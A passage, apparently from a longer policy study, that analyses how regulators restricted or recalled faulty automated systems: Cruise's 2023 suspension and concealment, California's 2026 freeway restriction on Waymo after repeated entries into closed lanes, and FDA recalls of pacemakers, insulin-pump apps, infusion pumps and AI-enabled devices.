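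A fair test of whether the suspension made Cruise's cars safer would compare their crashes per million driverless miles before and after it. Cruise never ran a driverless service again, so the second figure doesn't exist. At most, the evidence shows that Cruise had better software and closer supervision in late 2024 than a year before. GM closed the service before passengers could benefit from either.

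### Whether other companies learned to disclose

Every robotaxi company could see that concealment seemed to have left Cruise much worse off. Disclosing the dragging on 3 October would have been embarrassing, but three weeks later California suspended the company's permits. If fear of losing a permit makes companies candid, this case should have made other robotaxi companies more candid.

There is no good evidence that suspending Cruise's permit made other companies more open with regulators. No published study seems to have compared what they reported before and after October 2023, and other reporting rules could also explain any improvement. NHTSA had required crash reports since 2021, and in November 2024 the CPUC tightened its own requirements in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A company that reported more in 2025 may just have been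 following the new rules.

Some later conduct suggests that the industry has not learned to volunteer whatever a regulator might want. In March 2026, for example, Waymo refused to give basic figures about its stalled cars. That is much less serious than leaving a dragged pedestrian out of a crash report, and Waymo was at least open about refusing. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith (2024) found that Cruise withheld information even in its act of contrition. The company blacked out so much of Exponent's technical analysis that readers could not learn how many views its cameras captured.

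Smith, a law professor, also thinks the worst deception was of the public. Cruise gave reporters a statement and a video that left out the dragging, and decided not to correct the statement after learning the truth. None of the DMV's findings concerned what Cruise had told the press. The CPUC did object to the blog post. Still, a company reading the suspension orders would learn to be careful with the DMV, but might not conclude that it owed the public the same honesty.

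The orders also punished the crash and the silence together, so a rival couldn't tell what would have happened if Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October. The DMV might have accepted a quick repair, or it might have suspended the permits anyway, since it had separately found the cars unsafe. In that case, candour would only have brought the suspension forward by three weeks. The risk that sanctions will encourage concealment is a general problem of deterrence, but a regulator can reduce it by saying how much of a penalty is for the fault and how much is for hiding it.

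The timing suggests that the DMV's finding that Cruise had misled it mattered more than its finding that the cars were unsafe. The DMV had the full video on 13 October and waited 11 days to suspend the permits, which is a long time if it thought the cars too dangerous to leave on the road, although it may have needed the time to investigate. On 16 October its officials told Cruise that the company had misled them. A week later, a consultant working for Cruise heard from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it believed it had never seen the full video. NHTSA received the video the day after the crash and opened an investigation, but it did not order the cars off the road.

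### Proportionate to the concealment, or too blunt

Defenders of the suspension can argue that the DMV had to judge the fleet largely on what Cruise told it, since it did not ride in the cars or read the code. It had just discovered that Cruise had met with it about a serious crash without mentioning the worst part. The DMV couldn't know what else Cruise had left out, and limiting the cars' speed or territory would not have made the company's reports more trustworthy. A fine would have done little, since the CPUC's maximum came to $112,500. The DMV also left Cruise a way forward by permitting supervised tests and stating what it wanted to know.

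The decision had local support. San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu applauded it in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) and again asked the CPUC to reverse its approval of a larger robotaxi service. KQED reported that a leader of the Teamsters union, which wants human operators kept in large vehicles, called the suspension "too little too late". A state legislator also backed the DMV, although he had found his own Cruise ride safe and cautious.

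On the morning of the suspension, Vogt made a last appeal to the DMV's director, asking whether the agency really wanted to suspend a permit over an accident that a human driver had started. The Nissan driver did cause the first impact, although some early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car. Smith, who has no sympathy for the cover-up, also objects to reducing the event to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because this leaves out the driver who hit her and fled. But the DMV suspended the permits over what the car did after it had stopped and what the company did the next day, and Cruise was responsible for both.

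A more persuasive criticism is that the orders went further than either finding required. The fault appeared only after a collision, so the DMV could have sought an interim remedy that kept the cars still after any contact with a person until a remote worker had checked the scene. This might have occasionally blocked a lane, but it would have dealt with the known danger in every car. To address the concealment, the DMV could have demanded direct access to crash data or an independent monitor at Cruise's expense. The regulations may not have allowed it to impose such terms by order, but Cruise might have accepted them voluntarily, since it had agreed to a request in August and was pleading for a compromise in October.

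The lack of an end date also did unnecessary damage. A British driver banned for six months knows when they can drive again. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV and then the CPUC, with no timetable for either decision, while losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. This kind of uncertainty is hardest on investors, who may stop funding the company before its engineers finish their work.

Stopping the fleet was reasonable on the evidence the DMV had on 24 October. The failure was unexplained, there was no independent estimate of the risk, and the DMV couldn't trust what Cruise told it. The case for stopping every driverless car weakened once Cruise had produced a repair and identified a cause, which outside engineers later confirmed. The remaining problem was Cruise's honesty, which the DMV couldn't easily test while the cars were parked. The DMV could have set a date, perhaps 60 days away,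 to review its findings on safety and honesty separately. If the repair worked but the DMV still doubted Cruise's honesty, it could have let a small number of cars return, received their crash data directly, and checked Cruise's reports against it.

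## Restricting where the fleet may operate: Waymo and the freeways

When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it had no power to order anything milder. Since 28 April 2026 it has also been able to limit how a fleet operates. In November 2026 it used this power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways while they continued to operate in the cities.

Pony.ai, another developer, ran into the old all-or-nothing power before Cruise did. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. A tiny rounding error had caused the crash by making the driving system switch itself off, and Pony.ai corrected the code straight away. NHTSA concluded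 that the three affected cars didn't need to leave the road permanently. The DMV gave the permit back by late 2022, but required a safety driver.

### Limits short of suspension

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of the new rules that governs commercial service, lists four kinds of operating restriction. The DMV can reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area, and it can restrict the places, types of road or weather in which they drive. It can also shorten their hours and require a test driver or other staff on board. The list isn't exhaustive, so the DMV could presumably set a speed limit too. It could certainly order a school-hours limit like the one Austin's school district asked Waymo to accept but had no power to impose.

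Normally the DMV must give 30 days' written notice before an order takes effect. The grounds for an order can include misleading data, an unanswered request for information or an unreasonable risk of injury. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect, and if the DMV hasn't reached a decision by then, it has to postpone the order.

If a fleet poses an "imminent hazard", the DMV can restrict it at once. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints hears the case, so the DMV reviews its own decision.

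To end a restriction, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no deadline for the DMV to answer and no standard for what should satisfy it. A restriction could in principle last as long as Cruise's suspension did, although the company would keep most of its income.

The new rules also changed the test for immediately suspending a whole fleet because of how it drives. In 2023 the DMV had to find that Cruise's cars were "not safe for the public's operation". It now has to find an imminent hazard, which is the same finding it needs for an immediate restriction. The DMV therefore has to judge when a danger is bad enough to require a suspension rather than a restriction. The only guidance in the rules is that it may choose a restriction if the circumstances don't require more.

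The DMV can also immediately suspend or restrict any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. Manufacturers must send the DMV a copy of each recall report on the day they file it. If the DMV regularly suspended recalled fleets, developers would have even more reason to pass off safety repairs as routine improvements.

The smallest restriction in the rules lasts only as long as an emergency. Since July 2026, police, fire and other emergency officials have been able to close an area to driverless cars by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

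### Notices in place of tickets

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, the adopted rules have allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see such a car apparently break a traffic law. (The Assembly committee's paper gives the date as 1 January.) The officer records the offence, date, time, place and number plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour dangerous and asked for a priority review.

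A notice carries no fine and no penalty points, and the committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with one. It also pointed out that after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers and doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own offence. The rules do require a copy if the officer sees the offence without stopping the car.

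The notice is more useful for investigating the fleet than as a penalty. The DMV can respond by requiring the company to identify every incident of the same type, the software version each car was running, and what the company has done in response. A company that doesn't answer risks losing its permit. Because companies must also report their mileage every quarter, the DMV can then calculate how often the whole fleet makes the mistake that one officer reported in one car.

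### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks began in Phoenix. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

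On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached where the lanes merged.

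Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. By then the DMV had held its new powers for three weeks. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo described its limits as voluntary and said it had notified state and federal regulators itself.

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo reported the recall to NHTSA on 12 June, within the five working days the law allows (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all running the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. Waymo left out cars that ran the same generation but couldn't use freeways without a driver, because it thought the fault appeared only on freeways.

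The repair included new software that was better at recognising freeway construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Outside the software, Waymo changed how it identified planned roadworks and gave its remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered them.

Reports differ on when the cars returned to the freeways. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described the return on 29 July, but in the federal filing Waymo says it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June. Both accounts may be right, since the first freeway trips may have carried no paying passengers, but 25 June is the date to use for judging the repair. By then, Waymo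 had kept its cars off the freeways for 37 days.

### The state's order

The repaired cars soon drove into closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the federal notice for a later recall, 26E086, which lists at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes closed with cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

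The next day another Waymo car met a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car tried to pass the police and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman calling Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited repeated entries into active work zones and said the attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the decision. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff on board, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*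 (2026) reports that the company intends to do so.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which it announced the next day (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One was for the closed freeway lanes. The other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to, a fault Waymo had repaired before it filed.

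Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the number as 3,871, probably by reusing the figure from the June recall. Counts of the autumn incidents also vary. The total is eleven if it includes the three cars of 9 November, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven.

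The state's order still appears to be in force in early December 2026. The DMV said the order would last until Waymo showed that its corrections worked, and on 30 November Waymo was still developing a permanent repair for the closed-lane fault.

### Why the limit covers whole freeways

The fault appears only at lane closures, so a ban on all freeways looks too broad. In the invented example, a regulator could keep the fleet away from roadworks instead. Waymo tried something similar in April, when it improved how it tracked closures, and again in June, when it changed how it identified planned roadworks. The wording of its 6 November update suggests a third attempt, but cars entered closed lanes after each of the three.

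An order to avoid closed lanes doesn't work if the cars don't recognise a closed lane. Maps help only if someone has told the company about the closure and described it correctly. Whether a road is a freeway hardly ever changes, so the software can read it from the map, and the DMV can check compliance from the cars' locations. A restriction has to follow a boundary that the fleet can reliably detect, even if this also keeps the cars off many miles of road where nothing was wrong.

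California's permit rules have the same difficulty. A company must tell the DMV which conditions its cars can't handle reliably, and the rules give snow, fog and construction zones as examples. But a company that lists construction zones still needs cars that can detect when they are approaching one.

The DMV could perhaps have imposed a narrower restriction by banning freeway trips only overnight. If most of the closures were at night, this would have prevented most of the entries while still allowing daytime freeway trips. Waymo's June filing gives the dates of the spring events but not the times, so outsiders can't tell how well an overnight ban would have worked.

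A faster response might also have helped. Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May, as five had in Phoenix a month earlier. When one copy makes a mistake at a particular place, the company can direct all the others away from that place, which nobody can do with human drivers. An emergency message after the first car entered the lanes near Burlingame could have kept the other two out, unless they were only a few minutes behind.

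The freeway limit also leaves some related dangers in place. Road crews put out cones on city streets too, where slower traffic makes a mistake less deadly, but the June filing has no figures on how Waymo's cars handle those closures. A freeway ban doesn't address the fault with hand signals, which concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. If the software has a general weakness in following people who override the usual rules of the road, the DMV's order prevents the resulting errors only on freeways, where cars travel fastest.

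### Whether the ban lowers total harm

Passengers whose trips used to take the freeway now ride through city streets, which have more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, so any estimate of the net effect on safety needs assumptions about freeway driving.

Suppose a quarter of the 4 million miles Waymo drives each week were on freeways, and its cars had half as many injury crashes per mile there as in the city, where the rate is 0.67 per million miles. If every passenger stays with Waymo and travels the same distance on city streets, the ban adds about 17 injury crashes a year. Eight entries in 37 days is a rate of about 79 a year, so the ban prevents more injury crashes than it adds only if more than 22% of those entries would have injured someone.

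Eleven entries without a collision can't rule out a 22% risk per entry, because at that risk a run of eleven would still occur about once in 15 tries. But the true risk is probably well below 22%, so if every injury crash counts equally, the ban may do slightly more harm than good.

The answer changes if only crashes that seriously injure or kill someone count. Waymo's cars have about 0.01 such crashes per million miles, a rate based on very few events. Under the same assumptions, the ban would add roughly one every four years. A car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill or badly injure them, so the ban would prevent as many of these crashes as it adds if one entry in 300 would have ended with a worker being hit. Eleven entries are far too few to show that the risk is lower than that.

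It also matters who is at risk. Road workers stand in a closed lane because they rely on a promise that traffic will stay out, and safer city trips for other people don't make up for a car driving into that lane. If the DMV does the calculation separately for workers, the ban clearly makes them safer, but it slightly raises the risk for people on city streets.

The estimate favors the ban in one respect, because it leaves out passengers who won't accept a slower trip and will call a human driver who takes the freeway. eWeek notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about how long Waymo's cars took to cross town before the company had permission to use freeways. Each passenger who switches probably adds to the ban's drawbacks, and more will switch the longer it lasts. The case for the ban is good until the fault is repaired, but becomes weak soon after Waymo has a working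 repair.

### Whether the June repair failed

The DMV linked the autumn entries to the spring ones. Groveman said the autumn entries came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed the events of 18 May. This may well mean that the June repair didn't work, but there are other possible explanations.

A later release could have weakened the repair, just as an ordinary update had earlier broken the software's rule about school buses. The newer cars may also have contributed. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of the driving system, while the closed-lane recall in November covered the sixth as well. If most of the eleven cars belonged to the sixth generation, the autumn entries would be evidence mainly about a system that the June recall didn't cover. Published accounts don't give the number of cars from each generation.

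More driving may also explain why Waymo's entries barely fell, from thirteen in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May to eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo had restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring period, and its fleet grew over the summer. If freeway miles had doubled, a repair that halved the number of entries per mile would have produced much the same count.

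Counting cars is also a doubtful way to measure the software. Seven cars passing one badly marked closure can produce seven entries, while the same closure on a quiet road might produce one. The better measure is the share of closures that the cars handled correctly. Waymo could calculate it by comparing its cars' routes with the road authorities' records of roadworks, and the DMV has the power to ask for details of the underlying incidents.

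Even so, Waymo was too confident in June. It judged its cars ready for the freeway nine days after it started installing the update. By autumn, they were entering closed lanes about once every five days. The update of 6 November did no better over its first weekend. At the very least, Waymo's tests didn't include enough of the closures that its cars later encountered.

A Waymo spokesperson called the new recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company expands into more complex driving, and said its data confirm that it is making roads safer. Waymo also says the closed-lane fault happens in unusual circumstances. Eleven entries are very few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. However, the company's good average comes from city streets and is weak evidence of how its cars behave around road crews on a freeway.

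The two recalls also make the restriction look more useful. Waymo reported the closed-lane fault as a safety defect eight days after the DMV's order, before it had a repair to announce. In June it had taken three weeks to decide on a recall after seven cars entered closed lanes in one day. The order may have led Waymo to act faster, though by November the company also had a second set of failures to explain.

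### Effects outside California

The DMV has no authority over freeways in other states, but by 17 November Waymo had paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of the company's 13 operating areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts 15 metropolitan areas in all. Waymo called the pause temporary. Two days later, staying off freeways became the interim remedy in its federal recall.

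Cruise had done the same after its own suspension. This is partly because the cars run identical copies of the software. Once one state has called that software a hazard, a company that keeps running it in a neighboring state will find a crash there very hard to defend, in court and to the public. One well-informed regulator can therefore protect people in states without comparable rules.

This protection isn't dependable. If Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets only when the press reported it, cars with the same fault were using freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida for up to six days after California's order. Waymo and Cruise had wealthy parent companies and reputations to protect, and a company short of money might have kept driving wherever it legally could. The effect can also spread one regulator's mistake to other states. If the DMV has misjudged the danger, passengers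 in Miami are taking slower trips because of an order that no official in Florida has reviewed.

The restriction did not affect most of Waymo's business. According to the Assembly committee, the company was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, and its city service continued under the order. The restriction puts much less pressure on Waymo than the suspension put on Cruise. It also gives Waymo less reason to hide a fault, and leaves it with the income and supervised test drives it needs to find a repair.

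The main difference between the DMV's order and Waymo's own limits is who decides when they end. Waymo imposed the spring limits itself, and its federal filing mentions no outside approval before the cars returned to the freeways in June. Waymo can also end its pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as soon as it is satisfied with the next repair, but in California it will have to satisfy the DMV first.

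## Correcting medical software that patients depend on

Waymo's passengers can take slower roads while the company works on its software, but many patients have no such alternative. A patient who depends on a pacemaker can die if it stops, and someone whose insulin pump shuts down needs another source of insulin within hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore often leaves a faulty device in use while the manufacturer corrects it.

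### Powers over devices already on sale

According to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a recall can be a correction or a removal. In a correction, the manufacturer repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is. In a removal, the manufacturer takes the device somewhere else, even if only to repair it. A software update is a correction, and so are new instructions for an unchanged device.

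New instructions may not be enough to make a device safe. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a silicone breathing tube that could block patients' airways. The manufacturer sent its customers updated advice in 2022. It did not tell them to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints of harm ranging from weak breathing to death.

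The FDA sorts recalls by danger. Class I covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, of which 9% were Class I and 88% Class II. The class doesn't determine the remedy, so all the affected devices may stay in use even during a Class I recall.

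A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. Unlike a carmaker, a device maker that knows of a defect doesn't have to file this report until it begins a correction, though it must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Changes that only improve performance don't require a correction report, so a device maker, like a carmaker, is tempted to describe a safety repair as an improvement.

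Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to notify doctors and patients if a device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and no more practicable step would remove that risk. It can order a plan to repair or replace the device or refund its price, but only after offering a hearing and finding that notification alone isn't enough. It also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the manufacturer designed or built the device badly by the standards of the time, and that nobody else's careless installation, maintenance or use caused the risk.

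The agency tried both orders on Philips, which in June 2021 recalled 15 million breathing machines worldwide because they contained foam that could crumble into the air patients inhaled. The FDA says it ordered Philips in March 2022 to notify users of the recall because the company's own efforts had been inadequate. In May it proposed an order for repairs, replacements or refunds. Patients got an enforceable plan only in April 2024, through a court decree that Philips had negotiated with the agency.

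Meanwhile, sleep apnoea machines were on the FDA's shortage list for almost two years. The agency relayed doctors' concerns that some patients would face significant risks if they stopped using a recalled machine without an adequate alternative, and that replacing machines in the order people had applied would not protect those patients. Philips also gave some of the repaired machines wrong or duplicate serial numbers, a new fault that could make them run on the wrong prescription or give no treatment at all.

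The FDA's strongest power is the mandatory recall. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. It then orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA may extend the order to a recall with a timetable. The FDA can't recall a device from an individual patient. It also can't recall one from a hospital if it determines that removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it there, a comparison much like the one in the net-harm formula.

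The FDA has used this power four times since Congress created it in 1990, most recently in 1992. The orders covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. All the recalls GAO counted were voluntary, and in 96% of them the manufacturer had found the problem itself. Manufacturers know that the FDA could order a recall if they refuse, but the threat can't be very strong when the agency hasn't carried it out for more than 30 years and regards the procedure as slow and expensive.

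### Abbott's pacemakers and the risk of the repair

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report alleging security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation. A year later Abbott, which had since bought St. Jude, released an update to the software embedded in its pacemakers. The Washington Times (2017) reports that an attacker could have used the flaws to run down a pacemaker's battery or change its pacing. The update took about three minutes, but patients had to visit a clinic to get it.

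ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* reports that the flaws affected 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, and that the FDA knew of no patient harmed through them. But the update had a known risk. The FDA's notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gave failure rates from earlier firmware updates. In 0.161% of cases the device went back to its old firmware, in 0.023% it lost its programmed settings, and in 0.003% it stopped working completely.

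If all 465,000 American patients had the update, at those rates about 750 devices would return to the old firmware, 107 would lose their settings and 14 would fail completely. Assuming that a complete failure is as dangerous as a hacked pacemaker, the update would reduce harm only if attackers would otherwise have hurt more than 14 patients, or about one in 33,000, over the remaining life of the devices.

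A failed update is less dangerous than an attack because a doctor is present when it happens. The FDA suggested that patients who depend on pacing get the update where temporary pacing and a replacement device were available (Fornell, 2017). An attack could happen anywhere, but the attacker had to be near the patient, according to ICS-CERT (2017), a US government cybersecurity team. So although all the pacemakers shared the flaws, nobody could exploit them in every patient at once. An intruder might be able to do that to a fleet of AI copies that takes its instructions over the internet.

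The FDA asked doctors and patients to discuss the update at the next regular visit and to consider the device's age, the patient's dependence on it and the patient's wishes. It didn't recommend removing the pacemakers, which would have meant surgery to prevent an attack on the device that might never happen. Because the risk of the update and the patients' wishes varied, two people with the same pacemaker and the same flaw could reasonably make different choices. A robotaxi company has no such reason to leave some cars unrepaired.

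In April 2018 Abbott released a firmware update for some of its implanted defibrillators, which can shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. This time the FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients, though still at a regular visit or when convenient (American Hospital Association (2018)). The update addressed security flaws and batteries that could run down rapidly. The battery fault could hurt a patient without any attacker, which may explain the firmer advice.

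### Tandem's app and a repair that didn't hold

Tandem Diabetes Care makes an insulin pump that patients can monitor and partly control from a phone. On 12 February 2024 it released version 2.7 of its iPhone app. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone would automatically restart it each time. Each restart increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery. A pump that shuts down stops delivering insulin, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

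Tandem began a recall on 18 March and wrote to customers eight days later. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists the recall as Class I, with 85,863 affected copies. By 15 April, 224 injuries had been reported, or about one for every 380 copies, and no deaths. Tandem told users to keep using the pump, but asked them to install version 2.7.1, charge the pump fully before sleeping, and always carry backup supplies for taking insulin.

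The new version didn't solve the problem. On 9 August, Tandem Diabetes Care told users in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction Update* (2024) that their pumps might still be losing charge too quickly and that it did not yet have another update. Version 2.8.2 came out on 20 August. By then, users had been exposed to the fault for 190 days since the first faulty release, and for most of that time they could have believed they had already installed the repair.

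It is hard to tell how much version 2.7.1 helped. Tandem's letter attributes 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations to that version. Its press announcement three days later, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024), gives the same 107 as the total for the whole recall. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the FDA's 224, though Tandem counted confirmed events and the FDA counted reported ones. If the letter is right, a large share of the known harm came after the first repair.

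Recalling the pumps would have made thousands of people change how they took their insulin because of a fault in a phone app. Tandem could instead have told people to delete the app and use the pump's own controls until a reliable version of the app was ready, an option its letters don't mention. They would have lost the display and alerts on their phones, which some rely on, and the ability to order a dose by phone. For the 11 days in August when Tandem knew that its repair had failed and had no replacement, this might still have been better advice than to keep using the app and watch the battery.

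Unlike Waymo, Tandem depended on its users to install each update, so its recall wasn't complete until they had read the message and done so. The danger was greatest at night, when a sleeping patient might miss the pump's low-battery alarm.

### Two years to replace Baxter's pumps

Hospitals used Baxter's Colleague infusion pumps to deliver fluids and drugs into patients' veins at a controlled rate. The FDA had been trying to get the pumps' faults corrected since 1999. It seized pumps in 2005, and in June 2006 it obtained a consent decree, a court order Baxter had agreed to, which stopped new sales. As many as 200,000 pumps stayed in use. The pumps had seven Class I recalls between 2005 and 2009 for faults in software, hardware and batteries (FDA, *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action*, 2010).

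In April 2010 Baxter proposed another round of corrections to the pumps, to start in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA called this timetable unacceptable and ordered the company to recall and destroy all the pumps. In its explanation to hospitals, the agency cited serious adverse events but gave no total for injuries or deaths.

The FDA let hospitals keep using the pumps while they changed to other models. Its final order of 13 July 2010 gave them 24 months. The agency had asked hospitals how long they needed and considered how quickly other manufacturers could supply replacements. Without pumps, nurses would have had to control infusions by hand or by gravity drip, which have their own risks.

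Hospitals had to justify using the extra time. Under the order (FDA, 2010), each hospital had four months to send Baxter a certificate of medical necessity, in which a senior manager explained why the hospital still needed the pumps and when it expected to remove them. Baxter had to stop servicing pumps at any hospital that didn't send one. Having more patients did not by itself count as a medical necessity. Baxter also had to prepare a guide listing suitable alternatives and all the known faults, since hospitals could be using the faulty pumps for up to two more years.

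Owners could choose a replacement or a refund of up to 90% of the purchase price. A hospital that had paid $5,000 for a pump in June 2005 would get $4,000 back. The FDA stopped counting depreciation at June 2006, so Baxter's four years of unsuccessful repairs didn't reduce hospitals' refunds.

Baxter's rejected plan would have started repairs in May 2012, leaving all the pumps uncorrected for at least another 22 months. The order allowed pumps to stay in use until July 2012, but hospitals could replace them sooner. If they did so at a steady rate over the 24 months, the average pump would be in use for only 12, cutting exposure by about 45% or more. The reduction would be smaller if most hospitals waited until the end. The replacements were also models without the Colleague's history of failed corrections.

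Baxter set aside $400 million to $600 million for the recall. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010) quotes its chief executive as saying that the situation had "languished far beyond what it should have". The FDA also took too long. Replacing the pumps over two years was a sensible way to protect patients, but the agency could have sought this in 2006, when it stopped the sales. The sales ban kept the number of pumps from growing but did not protect patients already connected to one.

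The FDA ordered the Baxter recall under a court decree it had obtained four years earlier, in 2006, rather than under its mandatory recall power. It has no such decree against most manufacturers. Shapiro (2010), in *It's Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall*, describes the case as the closest the agency had come to using its mandatory recall power. He believed the agency had never used it, although GAO has since recorded the four early cases.

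### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA keeps a public list of devices that use AI, most of which help doctors read medical images. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 of these devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60, or 6.3%. Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

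About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the FDA's clearance, roughly twice the share for comparable devices in general. That share could be partly inflated because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But the early peak seems to be real, because it also appears when the researchers account for the devices' age. They estimate that 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two years, and 0.9% a year in the two after that.

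Lee and colleagues also checked whether the manufacturer had reported testing the device on clinical data. Devices without such testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Those companies may also have sold many more units, giving faults more chances to appear.

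The study depends on what manufacturers chose to publish about their testing. It also leaves out software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so a company that quietly repairs its product every month would look better than one that reports each repair. It counts each pairing of a device and a recall number as an event, so a single problem could count several times.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support to the link between testing and recalls. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found recalls of 43, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no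 reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely.

The study's main conclusion is about devices with missing information about clinical studies. These had 1.39 times the hazard of a recall, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no effect. However, adjusting for problems that users reported after launch may have hidden part of a real effect. If poor testing causes those problems, adjusting for them removes some of the effect of poor testing.

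Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. In the same study, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the software-only products. A manufacturer can recall a scanner with an AI feature because of a faulty cable. Recalls were most strongly linked to problems in how people used the devices, which may include using them in settings the manufacturer hadn't planned for.

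The FDA last ordered a device recall in 1992, and the first device in Ren and colleagues' sample was approved in 1995. If that device is the oldest on the agency's list, the FDA had never ordered a recall of an AI-enabled device by the end of 2025. Manufacturers decided on all the recalls in both studies, sometimes after the FDA had pointed out a problem.

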